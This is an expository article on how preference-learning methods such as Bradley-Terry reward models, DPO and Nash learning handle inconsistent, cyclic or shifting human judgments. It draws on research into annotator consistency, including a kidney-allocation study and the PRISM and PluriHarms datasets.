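The value of β determines how strongly the trained model favours a response that a modest majority prefers. Suppose A and B start out equally likely and the gap between their scores is ln 3. The trained model would write A three times as often as B if β were 1, and 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as often if β were 0.1. RLHF with a separate reward model optimizes toward the same solution, so it has the same effect. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the scores can grow large at this stage.

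Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can in theory represent any set of scores that the Bradley-Terry formula allows, but real networks are less flexible. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the network can't produce the ideal probabilities, DPO finds the closest ones it can produce, and what counts as closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The trained model can reverse a preference, or even get a lower average reward than the starting model. DPO also controls only relative probabilities, so the chosen and rejected answers can both become less likely while their ratio moves the right way, as Wills, Li and colleagues point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

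### What the formula assumes about the person

Applied to pooled labels, the basic formula makes some strong assumptions about the annotator:

- She has one score for each answer, and it stays the same for as long as the labelling lasts.
- Her choice depends only on the two scores. It makes no difference which answer is on the left, what she read before, or how the question is worded.
- Her lapses and moods are independent from one comparison to the next, so a hundred labels are a hundred separate pieces of evidence.
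- She hesitates only when two scores are close. A long or technical pair is no noisier than a short one.
- If she usually picks A over B and B over C, she picks A over C at least as often as she makes the more lopsided of those two choices.
- All the other annotators have the same scores as she does.

Statisticians can relax several of these assumptions. Fang and colleagues describe versions that let scores vary over time, adjust for context, or model a mixture of groups with different scores. These versions need either more information than the label alone, such as when the annotator gave it, or further assumptions about the groups.

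The assumptions don't specify what a score represents. In Thurstone's account, the annotator's impression varies, and each label accurately reports her impression at the time. Developers more often assume that her preference is fixed and that some labels fail to reflect it. Both views use the same equations, so a good fit is not evidence for either. Neither view covers the annotator who changed her ranking of the business-plan answers for a reason, because the basic formula allows only one ranking. A version with time-varying scores could represent the change, but it would not distinguish an improvement in her judgment from a change of mood.

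### What a 75% win rate can mean

If the scores of two answers can be adjusted freely, the loss for that pair depends only on how many times each answer won. Very different groups of annotators can therefore produce the same gap between the scores.

| Who gave the 100 labels | A's share | Score gap | Chance that the same person would give the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who picks A three times in four, at random | 75% | 1.10 | 62.5% |
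| 75 people who always pick A and 25 who always pick B | 75% | 1.10 | 100% |
| 50 people who always pick A and 50 who choose at random | 75% | 1.10 | 75% on average |

One annotator may also have picked B the first 25 times, seen a reason to prefer A, and picked A the next 75 times. The gap is again 1.10, although she would now pick A every time.

These cases call for different decisions from the developer. A model that always gives answer A will disappoint people only slightly if everyone is wavering, but if a quarter of them firmly prefer B, it will give those people the answer they consider worse every time.

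The last column of the table shows that a second answer from the same person would help. Halpern and colleagues report that with one comparison per annotator, no method can distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. With two comparisons per annotator, the mix of people can be recovered under certain assumptions about how their preferences are structured. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter result, that identifying the types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers. Such a ranking also contains several linked judgments from one person, so both results are reasons against collecting isolated labels and discarding the annotator's identity.

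### What the fit recovers when the assumptions fail

Training produces scores whether or not the assumptions hold. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, training finds the choice probabilities closest to the real ones among those the formula allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data.

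Suppose people finally compare A with C from the earlier three answers, and A wins 75 times in 100 rather than the predicted 90. The order A, B, C is still consistent, but the gap between A and C would have to be both 1.10 and 2.20, which is impossible. If all three pairs count equally, the best fit puts neighbouring answers about 0.76 apart. It predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, B beats C 68% of the time, and A beats C 82% of the time, so all three predictions are wrong by about seven points.

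Wills and colleagues give the general condition for a set of scores to reproduce the choices. For every three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. They prove that a larger network can remove the error that comes from a network being too simple, but not the error that arises when this condition fails.

More data doesn't remove the error that arises when choices don't follow the formula. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. When the data followed the formula, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8. When the data didn't follow it, the error fell from 10.2 points to 6.6, even though the scores were approaching the best available.

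With many annotators who disagree, the fit behaves like a voting system. Halpern and colleagues show that, if every answer can have its own score and the data are unlimited, the fit ranks answers by their Borda score, which is an answer's average win rate against the other answers in the pool. When the loss is minimized, its gradient with respect to each score is zero, so each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the two rankings match.

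This ranking can go against the majority. Suppose the business plan example has a third answer, D, which is a clumsy rewording of the polite warning B. 60% of annotators rank the warm answer A first, then B, then D, and the other 40% rank them B, D, A. Most people prefer A to B, so a fit to those two answers alone would give A the higher score. But when all three pairs are compared equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to D. The fit then gives B the highest score and predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when 60% would choose A.

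The developer only added a near-duplicate answer, which language models often produce, and no annotator changed her mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone has to decide which answers count as similar.

The way developers build the pairs can change the gaps between scores even if the judge is perfectly consistent. A common method is to generate several answers, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with a weaker one. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive the resulting scores for the case where the weaker answer is a separate random draw. The scores rank the answers correctly, but the gaps depend on how many answers the judge chose from and don't measure how much she hesitates or cares. For example, suppose one answer is better than 90% of what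 the model writes and another is better than half. By their formula, the gap between the two is about 0.6 if the judge picks the best of two and about 4.1 if she picks the best of eight.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard to compare because the answers are about equally good from pairs that are hard because the important difference is easy to miss. Both produce labels near 50–50, so the formula wrongly treats the second kind as a small gap too. This matters for safety because a subtle error in a fluent answer can look like a near tie.

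Xing gives an example in which careful annotators would value A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. A's advantages are hard to spot, while B is obviously better than C. Hurried annotators pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. Most of them pick the better option in every pair, yet the fitted reward model ranks B above A, because B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%.

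A more sophisticated model can't recover the careful ranking from the same labels. Xing proves that almost any set of underlying values can explain the labels if we assume suitable levels of attention and leanings towards one answer or the other. Ruling out some of these explanations requires other evidence, and Xing suggests response times or experiments that give annotators more time and help.

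The theory gives little indication of how large these errors are in practice. Xing tested 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and found more inconsistency around loops of models than chance would explain. But using a single score per model lost only about 0.001 bits per vote after allowing for sampling noise, compared with the one bit in a fair coin toss. The votes pool many requests and many people, which can create misfit even when each person is consistent. They also reflect each model's average performance, so they don't show how badly a single score fits the answers to any one request.

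## Comparisons that no single score can represent

A reward model gives each answer one score, so it can only represent choices that fit a single ranking. Suppose annotators compare three answers to the same request, A, B and C, 30 times per pair. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and C beats A 20 times. These choices form a cycle, so any ranking of the three puts some answer above one that usually beats it.

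### The best fit to a cycle

Each of the three answers wins 20 comparisons against one rival and 10 against the other, or 30 out of 60. If a Bradley-Terry fit starts with equal scores, each win raises an answer's score by as much as each loss lowers it, so the scores stay equal. No other score gaps give a lower loss. The fitted model therefore predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, when the real split is two to one.

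Three answers that nobody could tell apart would get the same scores. RLHF would therefore not favour any one of them over the others, and the language model would keep writing them in the proportions it started with.

If the developer leaves out the comparisons between A and C, the fitted model adds the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C. It then predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, when A would win only a third of the time.

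Fang and colleagues explain the problem by counting. With n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair can have its own probability. Only n − 1 of the n scores are free, since only the gaps between scores matter. Three answers have three probabilities and two free scores, ten have 45 and 9, and a hundred have 4,950 and 99.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) splits the log-odds for all the pairs into a part that comes from score gaps and a cyclic part that the scores miss. For three answers, the cyclic part is the average of the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. In the cycle where each of these preferences holds two times in three, all three log-odds are ln 2, or about 0.69. The cyclic part is therefore also 0.69, and the score gaps are all zero.

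Choices can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. In the earlier case, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A are 1.10, 1.10 and −1.10, and their average, 0.37, is the cyclic part. Removing it leaves neighbouring answers 0.73 apart, whereas the best Bradley-Terry fit put them 0.76 apart. The difference is small, but it illustrates Okahara and colleagues' warning that a fit to wins and losses doesn't cleanly separate the ranking from the cyclic part.

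### One person or three people

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe Jim, a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She picks the alumni centre over the business library two times in three, and at the same rate she picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. Jim questions her rationality, but she always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day.

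| Adviser's teaching day | Or three separate annotators | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | First annotator | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | Second annotator | B, C, A |
| Friday | Third annotator | C, A, B |

Suppose three annotators who never change their minds rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, perhaps because one prioritises accuracy, another warmth and the third brevity. Two of them put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785. Pooling the annotators' comparisons gives the same numbers as one adviser who switches evenly among the three rankings.

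A developer would want to handle the two cases differently. A system that serves the adviser must take the day into account, while the three annotators need either three different systems or a compromise. If the labels have no names or dates, the developer can't tell which case applies.

Language models can produce similar patterns when they choose repeatedly between pairs of items. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores, and recovers separate consistent orderings behind apparent cycles. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures notoriously difficult to analyse. Even with a successful mixture, the developer must still work out which ordering applies to the next request.

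### Cycles within one person

A person's choices might also form a cycle without any change in circumstances, because of the rule they use to choose. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to elicit such cycles. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, gamble e offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, and the other three were equally spaced between them. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc. He expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and take the bigger prize, but to take the better chance when the difference was large.

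Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose first choices leaned this way. Each then compared every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight showed majority cycles, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and five of the six were statistically significant by his own test.

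An annotator could easily choose the warmer of two responses unless the other is obviously more accurate. Suppose response C is slightly more accurate than B, and B slightly more accurate than A, while A is the warmest and C the coldest. She may pick A over B and B over C, but C over A, because only the difference in accuracy between A and C is large enough to be obvious.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that a majority cycle doesn't show that anyone ever held a cyclic preference. Jim's adviser had a perfectly good ranking every day. They therefore ask whether some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced a person's choices. With up to five options, one can do so exactly when every three options, in every order, satisfy

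P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose a person's choices come from a mixture of consistent rankings. If 90% of the rankings put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% do both and therefore put A above C. In general, the rate of choosing A over B plus the rate of choosing B over C, minus the rate of choosing A over C, cannot exceed 1. The two-in-three cycle just meets this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another adviser in the story picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His choices look more orderly, but they give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of consistent rankings can produce them.

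When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight students broke the inequality, but the violation was statistically significant for only one. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, and only one student broke the inequality significantly, in two of the sets. Consistent rankings that vary from moment to moment can therefore explain most of the data, though Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of cyclic preferences might fit the same choices.

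Later analyses have found less support for consistent rankings. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews Bayesian tests, which compare how well competing models predict the data. These tests give strong evidence against the inequality for three of Tversky's eight students and for about a quarter of the participants in four replications. All five studies used gambles designed to produce cycles, so the proportion is probably lower in everyday choices.

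Some cycles come from a sensible-sounding rule: always choose the lottery more likely to pay more. Suppose each of three lotteries pays one of three equally likely amounts. A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 on average, but A has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than B, B has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than C, and C has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than A. Someone who follows the rule will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on random variation in consistent preferences.

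The way researchers display the options also affects how consistent people's choices are. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity under the 2011 method, but much more consistent choices when the display helped people judge each option as a whole. Tversky had similarly suggested that people who see options one at a time tend to form an overall view of each, while people who see them feature by feature tend to compare the features. Annotators often see two answers side by side, so the layout may cause some of the cycles in their labels.

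### When a third option changes the choice

When extended to larger sets in the usual way, giving each option a single score also implies that a third option can't change how the first two compare. Fang and colleagues state this formally as Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative chance of choosing one option over another stays the same whatever else is available. In the standard counterexample, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the town then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. Equal scores for all three would mean that only a third of commuters now drive, but the drivers would presumably keep driving and the bus passengers would split between the two colours.

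This problem arises in labelling when annotators rank several answers at once and the developer splits the ranking into pairs. The label for each pair may then depend on answers outside that pair.

In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others, can make people more likely to choose the option it resembles. Suppose the business-plan annotator is torn between the warm answer A and the polite warning B, and the developer adds D, the clumsy rewording of B. D is worse than B in every respect but not clearly worse than A. B looks well written next to D, so she may pick B more often. D would then change her choice as well as the fitted ranking, whereas in the earlier example it changed only the ranking.

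The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. By the definitions of revealed preference, her choices are inconsistent, because the first reveals a strict preference for the small slice over the medium one and the second reveals the opposite.

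The annotator's switch looks like an error. D gives her no information about whether the user needs a warning, and she would probably reject its influence if someone pointed it out. The guest would stand by both choices, because the large slice made it polite to take the medium one. But in both cases the recorded choices show only that adding a third option reversed the preference between the first two.

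A developer could keep a single score for the guest by treating "the largest slice available" and "a medium slice when a larger one is available" as different options. They would need to know the whole menu and which facts about it matter to the guest. The developer could do the same for the annotator by treating "a warning next to a clumsier warning" as a separate option, but the reward model would then learn the decoy's influence as if it were something the annotator valued.

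### Models that drop the single score

The simplest alternative is a model that reads two answers together and predicts which one people will choose. It can represent cycles because it doesn't have to score each answer separately. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation required grows with the square of the number of answers. To rank 100 answers, an ordinary reward model computes 100 scores, while a pairwise model has 4,950 pairs to compare.

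The general preference model avoids most of this cost by giving each answer a short list of numbers, v, instead of one score. It calculates

s(y, y′) = v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

and predicts that people choose y over y′ with probability σ(s). W is a grid of numbers arranged so that swapping the two answers changes the sign of s. With two numbers per answer, we can picture the answers as points on a circle, where each answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. If A, B and C are evenly spaced, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With s equal to 0.8 times the sine of the angle between them, each wins exactly two times in three.

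On a circle, no answer can beat all three members of a cycle A, B and C. It would need all three within the half-circle ahead of it, but three answers that form a cycle never fit into one half. Longer lists help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, there is some cycle for which no answer can beat every member.

Huang and colleagues propose adding an ordinary score gap to the cyclic term, so that a clearly superior answer can have a high score while the others form a cycle. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, this hybrid improved on both the Bradley-Terry model and the general preference model by 1.23% when built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it. This modest improvement may not come from representing cycles, since a more flexible model can do better for other reasons. Huang and colleagues highlight the hybrid's results on ties, which aren't cycles.

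A model of pairwise preferences still doesn't determine which answers a language model should write. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats this as a game between two language models that each try to write the answer people prefer. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, write the aim as, in slightly different notation,

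max over π, min over π′ of: average U(y′, y) − KL(π, π_ref) + KL(π′, π_ref)

Here π generates y, its opponent π′ generates y′, and U(y′, y) increases with people's preference for y over y′. The two KL (Kullback-Leibler) terms are the usual penalties for moving away from the starting model, π_ref.

In the two-in-three cycle, a player that always writes A loses to one that always writes C. Without the penalties, the solution is to write each answer a third of the time, since no opponent can then win more than half the comparisons. Suppose the starting model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. RLHF with three equal scores would keep these proportions, while Nash learning would make C more common because it usually beats A. But dropping the single score gains nothing if the starting model already writes all three equally often, because both methods then leave it unchanged.

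Nash learning also handles near-duplicates. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators preferred the warm answer A to both B and D, but adding D made the Bradley-Terry fit rank B first. Without penalties, Nash learning always outputs A, with or without D, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. The other 40% of annotators then always get the answer they rank last.

Koriyama and Liang argue that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent, which may not be the right aim for a language model. They propose a procedure that starts from one answer and repeatedly replaces it with another that people tend to prefer. The chance of moving from x to y is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^U(x, y), and after enough steps the proportions of the different answers approach fixed values.

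They prove that both methods give the same result as RLHF when U is just a score gap. When the cyclic part is small, the two methods nearly agree and make most of their correction to RLHF by the second round of training. The gain from either method therefore depends on how cyclic people's preferences are. Xing tested single scores on Arena votes, which compare whole language models, and found little loss from using them.

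Cycles are much easier to find in games. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, fitted a model that doesn't assume an overall ranking to results from the computer game StarCraft II, where players choose between competing strategies. In more than 70% of groups of three players, their best model estimated that one player did at least as well against the stronger of the other two as against the weaker. The model needs only a manageable number of comparisons because it assumes that a few patterns explain most of the results. It can't supply a single true ranking, because there may not be one. The StarCraft result is a good reason to use such models for games, but it is weak evidence about how people judge answers.

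### Three rankings held in turn

None of these models represents people changing their minds for a reason. Huang and colleagues call their training method "dynamic" because training starts with the ranking part of the preferences and brings in the cyclic part later, but the preferences themselves stay the same.

In a second experiment, Tversky had students choose between college applicants. When he showed one student the cycles in his choices, the student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." The student then heard the rule that could have produced them and called it a reasonable way to choose. A general preference model could reproduce these cycles accurately, but it wouldn't show whether the student would keep the rule or change some of his choices, or which choices he would change.

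Suppose an annotator ranks three answers A, B, C in January, then B, C, A in February, and C, A, B in March. She has a good reason for each change and now rejects her first two rankings. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from each month, the pooled labels form the same two-in-three cycle as the adviser's choices. A general preference model can fit this cycle exactly, and a model trained on it with Nash learning without penalties would produce each answer a third of the time, although the annotator would now choose C every time. A mixture model might recover all three rankings, but the developer would still need other evidence to know that she stands by only the last one.

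## How often people give the same answer twice

Measuring how often people change their comparisons requires asking them the same question again, which developers seldom do. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that the same person rarely judges the same output twice in the most widely used RLHF datasets. Some of the most detailed evidence on repeated comparisons comes from medical ethics.

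### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways: number of dependent children, years of life they would gain, past drinking, past crimes, weight, hours they could work afterwards, time spent waiting, and chance of rejecting the kidney. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over two weeks.

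Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Someone who completed three to five sessions therefore answered each of the six comparisons six to ten times.

Some of the six were much easier than others. In one of the easier ones, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but B looked better on the other seven features. In one of the hardest, each patient had four advantages, which the extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* lists. Patient A had waited nine years rather than seven, could work 40 hours a week rather than 30, had committed no serious crimes rather than two, and was a normal weight rather than underweight. Patient B had four dependants rather than two, would gain 15 years of life rather than 10, didn't drink,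 and had a 1% rather than a 2% chance of rejecting the kidney.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed every attention check, such as a choice in which one patient was certain to reject the kidney. The analysis covers the 404 who also completed at least three sessions. People who keep coming back may be more careful than average, so ordinary crowd workers could be less consistent than these figures suggest.

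Participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. The usual answer is the one a person gave at least half the time, so even guessing would look fairly consistent by this measure. Someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would depart from their "usual" answer only about 38% of the time on average, because one side would usually come up more often by luck. A rate of 20% is therefore more than half the rate expected from guessing.

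To study when people changed their answers, the researchers used each person's other comparisons to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then calculated how close the two patients' scores were under those weights. People changed their answers more often when the scores were close and when they used many features, and slightly more often when they took longer to answer.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise. Answers are less stable when the two options have close scores, but this is weak support for their conclusion, because the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same pattern for someone whose scores never change. Such a person would depart from their usual answer 6% of the time when the scores differ by 2.75, and 20% of the time when they differ by 1.39.

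Comparing sessions gives better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then had the models predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models' predictions matched. Steady random noise wouldn't produce this trend, because the first session would resemble the last as closely as it resembles the second. But the trend was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

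### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median twice, once by how consistent their repeated answers were and once by how well their fitted models agreed from session to session.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | How they chose over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer as the sessions went on |
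| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Started with more features, then also narrowed them down |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Went on using many features |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing how much each one counted |

The researchers split the participants at the median, so about half had to count as less steady on each measure, however consistent people were overall. The two measures also overlap, because a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will vary from session to session even if the person's priorities don't. The last group therefore probably includes both people whose priorities shifted and people who just answered more erratically.

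Each pattern has an innocent explanation and a worrying one. People who relied on fewer features over time may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about. People who kept using many features may have had unsettled views or wanted to judge each case on its merits. Keswani and colleagues say that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

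The least steady group was also the hardest to predict. A Bradley-Terry model trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on half of everyone's answers did worse than the individual models for every group. However, its error rate was only 5 points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest.

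Noise alone could explain these differences. If someone picks A at random 80% of the time, no model can predict her picks more than 80% of the time. But when a model was trained on one session and tested on later ones, its errors in the least steady group also increased with the time between the two. The increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the other. This suggests that some people's priorities changed within two weeks, though it doesn't show why.

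The participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, and doctors might answer more consistently. Keswani and colleagues also expect larger changes over longer periods.

### Choosing between personalised answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest that is closer to ordinary labelling. The researchers took real questions that people had asked ChatGPT and had a model answer each one twice, once with facts about the person who asked, such as their job, tastes and recent activities, and once without. That person then said which answer they would rather receive, and whether it was slightly or much better.

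Ten of the participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called the answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it only slightly better.

With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the range is wider if the ten people differed in how consistent they were. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. The scale also had a middle option, "about the same", and moving to it from "slightly better" would count as a changed answer.

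Still, 68% is low given how favourable the conditions were. People were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked the pairs whose answers differed most substantially. The researchers considered the slight preferences so inconsistent that they tested their reward models only on the strong ones.

The retest result may look much worse than the kidney study's because the two measure different things. The retest measures how often two answers differ, while the kidney study measures how often people depart from their usual answer, which was at most 20% of the time on average. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time, any two of her answers will differ 32% of the time, which matches the retest, because either one could be the exception. By the same calculation, people would give two different answers about 11% of the time to the kidney comparison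 they answered most consistently.

People can be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. Judging how similar two answers are, for example, doesn't require weighing warmth against accuracy. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. Their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay, even with the answers in reverse order.

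### What a repeat rate can't show

A person's answers can vary even if her preference never changes. Suppose she picks A with a fixed probability p, and each pick is independent of the last. She gives the same answer twice if she picks A both times or B both times, so

P(same answer twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, the chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. We would therefore expect the 68% in the retest if everyone had a steady four-to-one leaning towards one of the answers and nobody changed their mind.

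Other explanations fit equally well. Each row of the table below describes a different group of people who would give the same answer twice 68% of the time. The last column assumes they answer a third time.

| What people are like | Same answer twice | If the first two answers differ, chance that the third matches the second |
|---|---|---|
| They always have an 80% chance of giving their usual answer | 68% | 50% |
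| They have firm views on 36% of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest | 68% | 50% |
| They change their minds for good on 32% of the pairs and never waver on the rest | 68% | 100% |

A third answer helps distinguish a fixed leaning from a lasting change of mind. Someone with a fixed leaning has the same chance of choosing A each time, so she is as likely to answer A, B, A as B, A, A. If her first two answers differ, the third is therefore equally likely to match either one. If she has changed her mind for good, the third will match the second. The retest collected only two answers, so it can't distinguish between these cases. The kidney study collected at least six answers to each repeated comparison, which would be enough for this test.

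Even a lasting change is a revision only if the person accepts the reason for it. The business-plan annotator might switch permanently to B because she saw the losses, because a supervisor told her to pick the shorter answer, or because she got tired of reading and settled on a shortcut. All three would produce the pattern in the last row.

A high repeat rate doesn't guarantee good labels either. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice each time she sees a pair. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer also had emotional support in mind. Her answers will be stable, but they will measure something other than what the developer wanted. People may also repeat an answer just because they remember giving it.

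Developers could measure annotators' consistency at little cost by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They say that 15 to 20 repeated items are enough to estimate one annotator's consistency, which seems optimistic. With 20 repeats, someone whose true rate of giving the same answer twice is 68% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 85%. A test of that size would catch only some of the people who answer every item at random, though pooling results from many annotators would give a good estimate of the overall rate.

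### When there may be no preference to repeat

Some people answer questions on which they have no view, and political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions had little correlation with the answers they gave at another time. Many seemed to be answering almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people answer without a view to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the spread of answers changes greatly when surveys add an "I don't know" option.

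Many labelling tasks don't offer that option, and some, like those that used Anthropic's eight-point scale, don't allow a tie either. The second row of the table above shows a possible result, in which a mixture of firm views and coin tosses has the same repeat rate as a steady leaning. Unlike a steady leaning, the coin tosses carry no information about anyone's values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of situations because she weighs legitimate considerations differently each time, it is reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

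Repeating the same question cannot reveal a preference reversal. A gambler in the Las Vegas experiment could have chosen the safer bet every time she was asked to choose, and priced the riskier one higher every time she was asked for prices. Her answers to each question would be completely consistent. To detect the reversal, the researcher has to change the question and keep the options the same.

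### Scores for the same reply and the same request

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, also out of 100. The researchers sorted the inconsistent scores in PRISM into four categories.

| Category | What it means | Cases | One person's scores for the same reply |
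|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but answers anyway | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | 4 | A reply that just repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 |
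| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may not be settled yet | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

These 44 cases don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers chose them for being inconsistent. They started with 136 pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. When they required the replies to be identical, 65 pairs were left, so more than half of the original pairs contained two different replies. Requiring the replies to come from the same model reduced the number to 44. The researchers did not count how many identical replies received similar scores both times.

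The proportions in the table also depend heavily on how the researchers sorted the cases. They counted all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a polite greeting. Another seven non-attitudes came from factual questions. The 57% share of non-attitudes therefore mostly reflects how many of the 44 cases were small talk or simple facts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting required judgment and that a non-attitude can look just like a very unstable constructed preference.

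They also have no separate category for revision. The person who scored the neutral reply about Kanye West at 87 and later at 54 may have decided on reflection that it was evasive. If so, the second score corrects the first, but we can't tell from the two numbers alone.

An annotator's scores can also change while her preference between two answers stays the same. She might score answers A and B at 60 and 80 one day, then at 30 and 50 the next because she has become stricter. A 30-point drop is a serious inconsistency by the researchers' standard, but she prefers B by 20 points on both days. The PRISM results may therefore exaggerate how unstable pairwise labels would be.

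PluriHarms examined how people rated requests with the same meaning but different wording. One request asked for steps to "override boron control systems" in a nuclear reactor while ignoring alarms. Another asked how to increase the reactor's power by "manipulating boron levels" while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated the first request 100 for harm and the second 0. Across three such pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

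How much of this is due to wording depends on whether the requests were equivalent, which a single researcher decided. In one of the three pairs, both requests asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one added "without exploiting them". Elsewhere in the analysis, the researchers treat a stated safety purpose as a good reason to rate a request as less harmful.

The paper finds that leaving out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. It measures inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary across requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by the variation expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. This measure doesn't require anyone to rate the same request twice.

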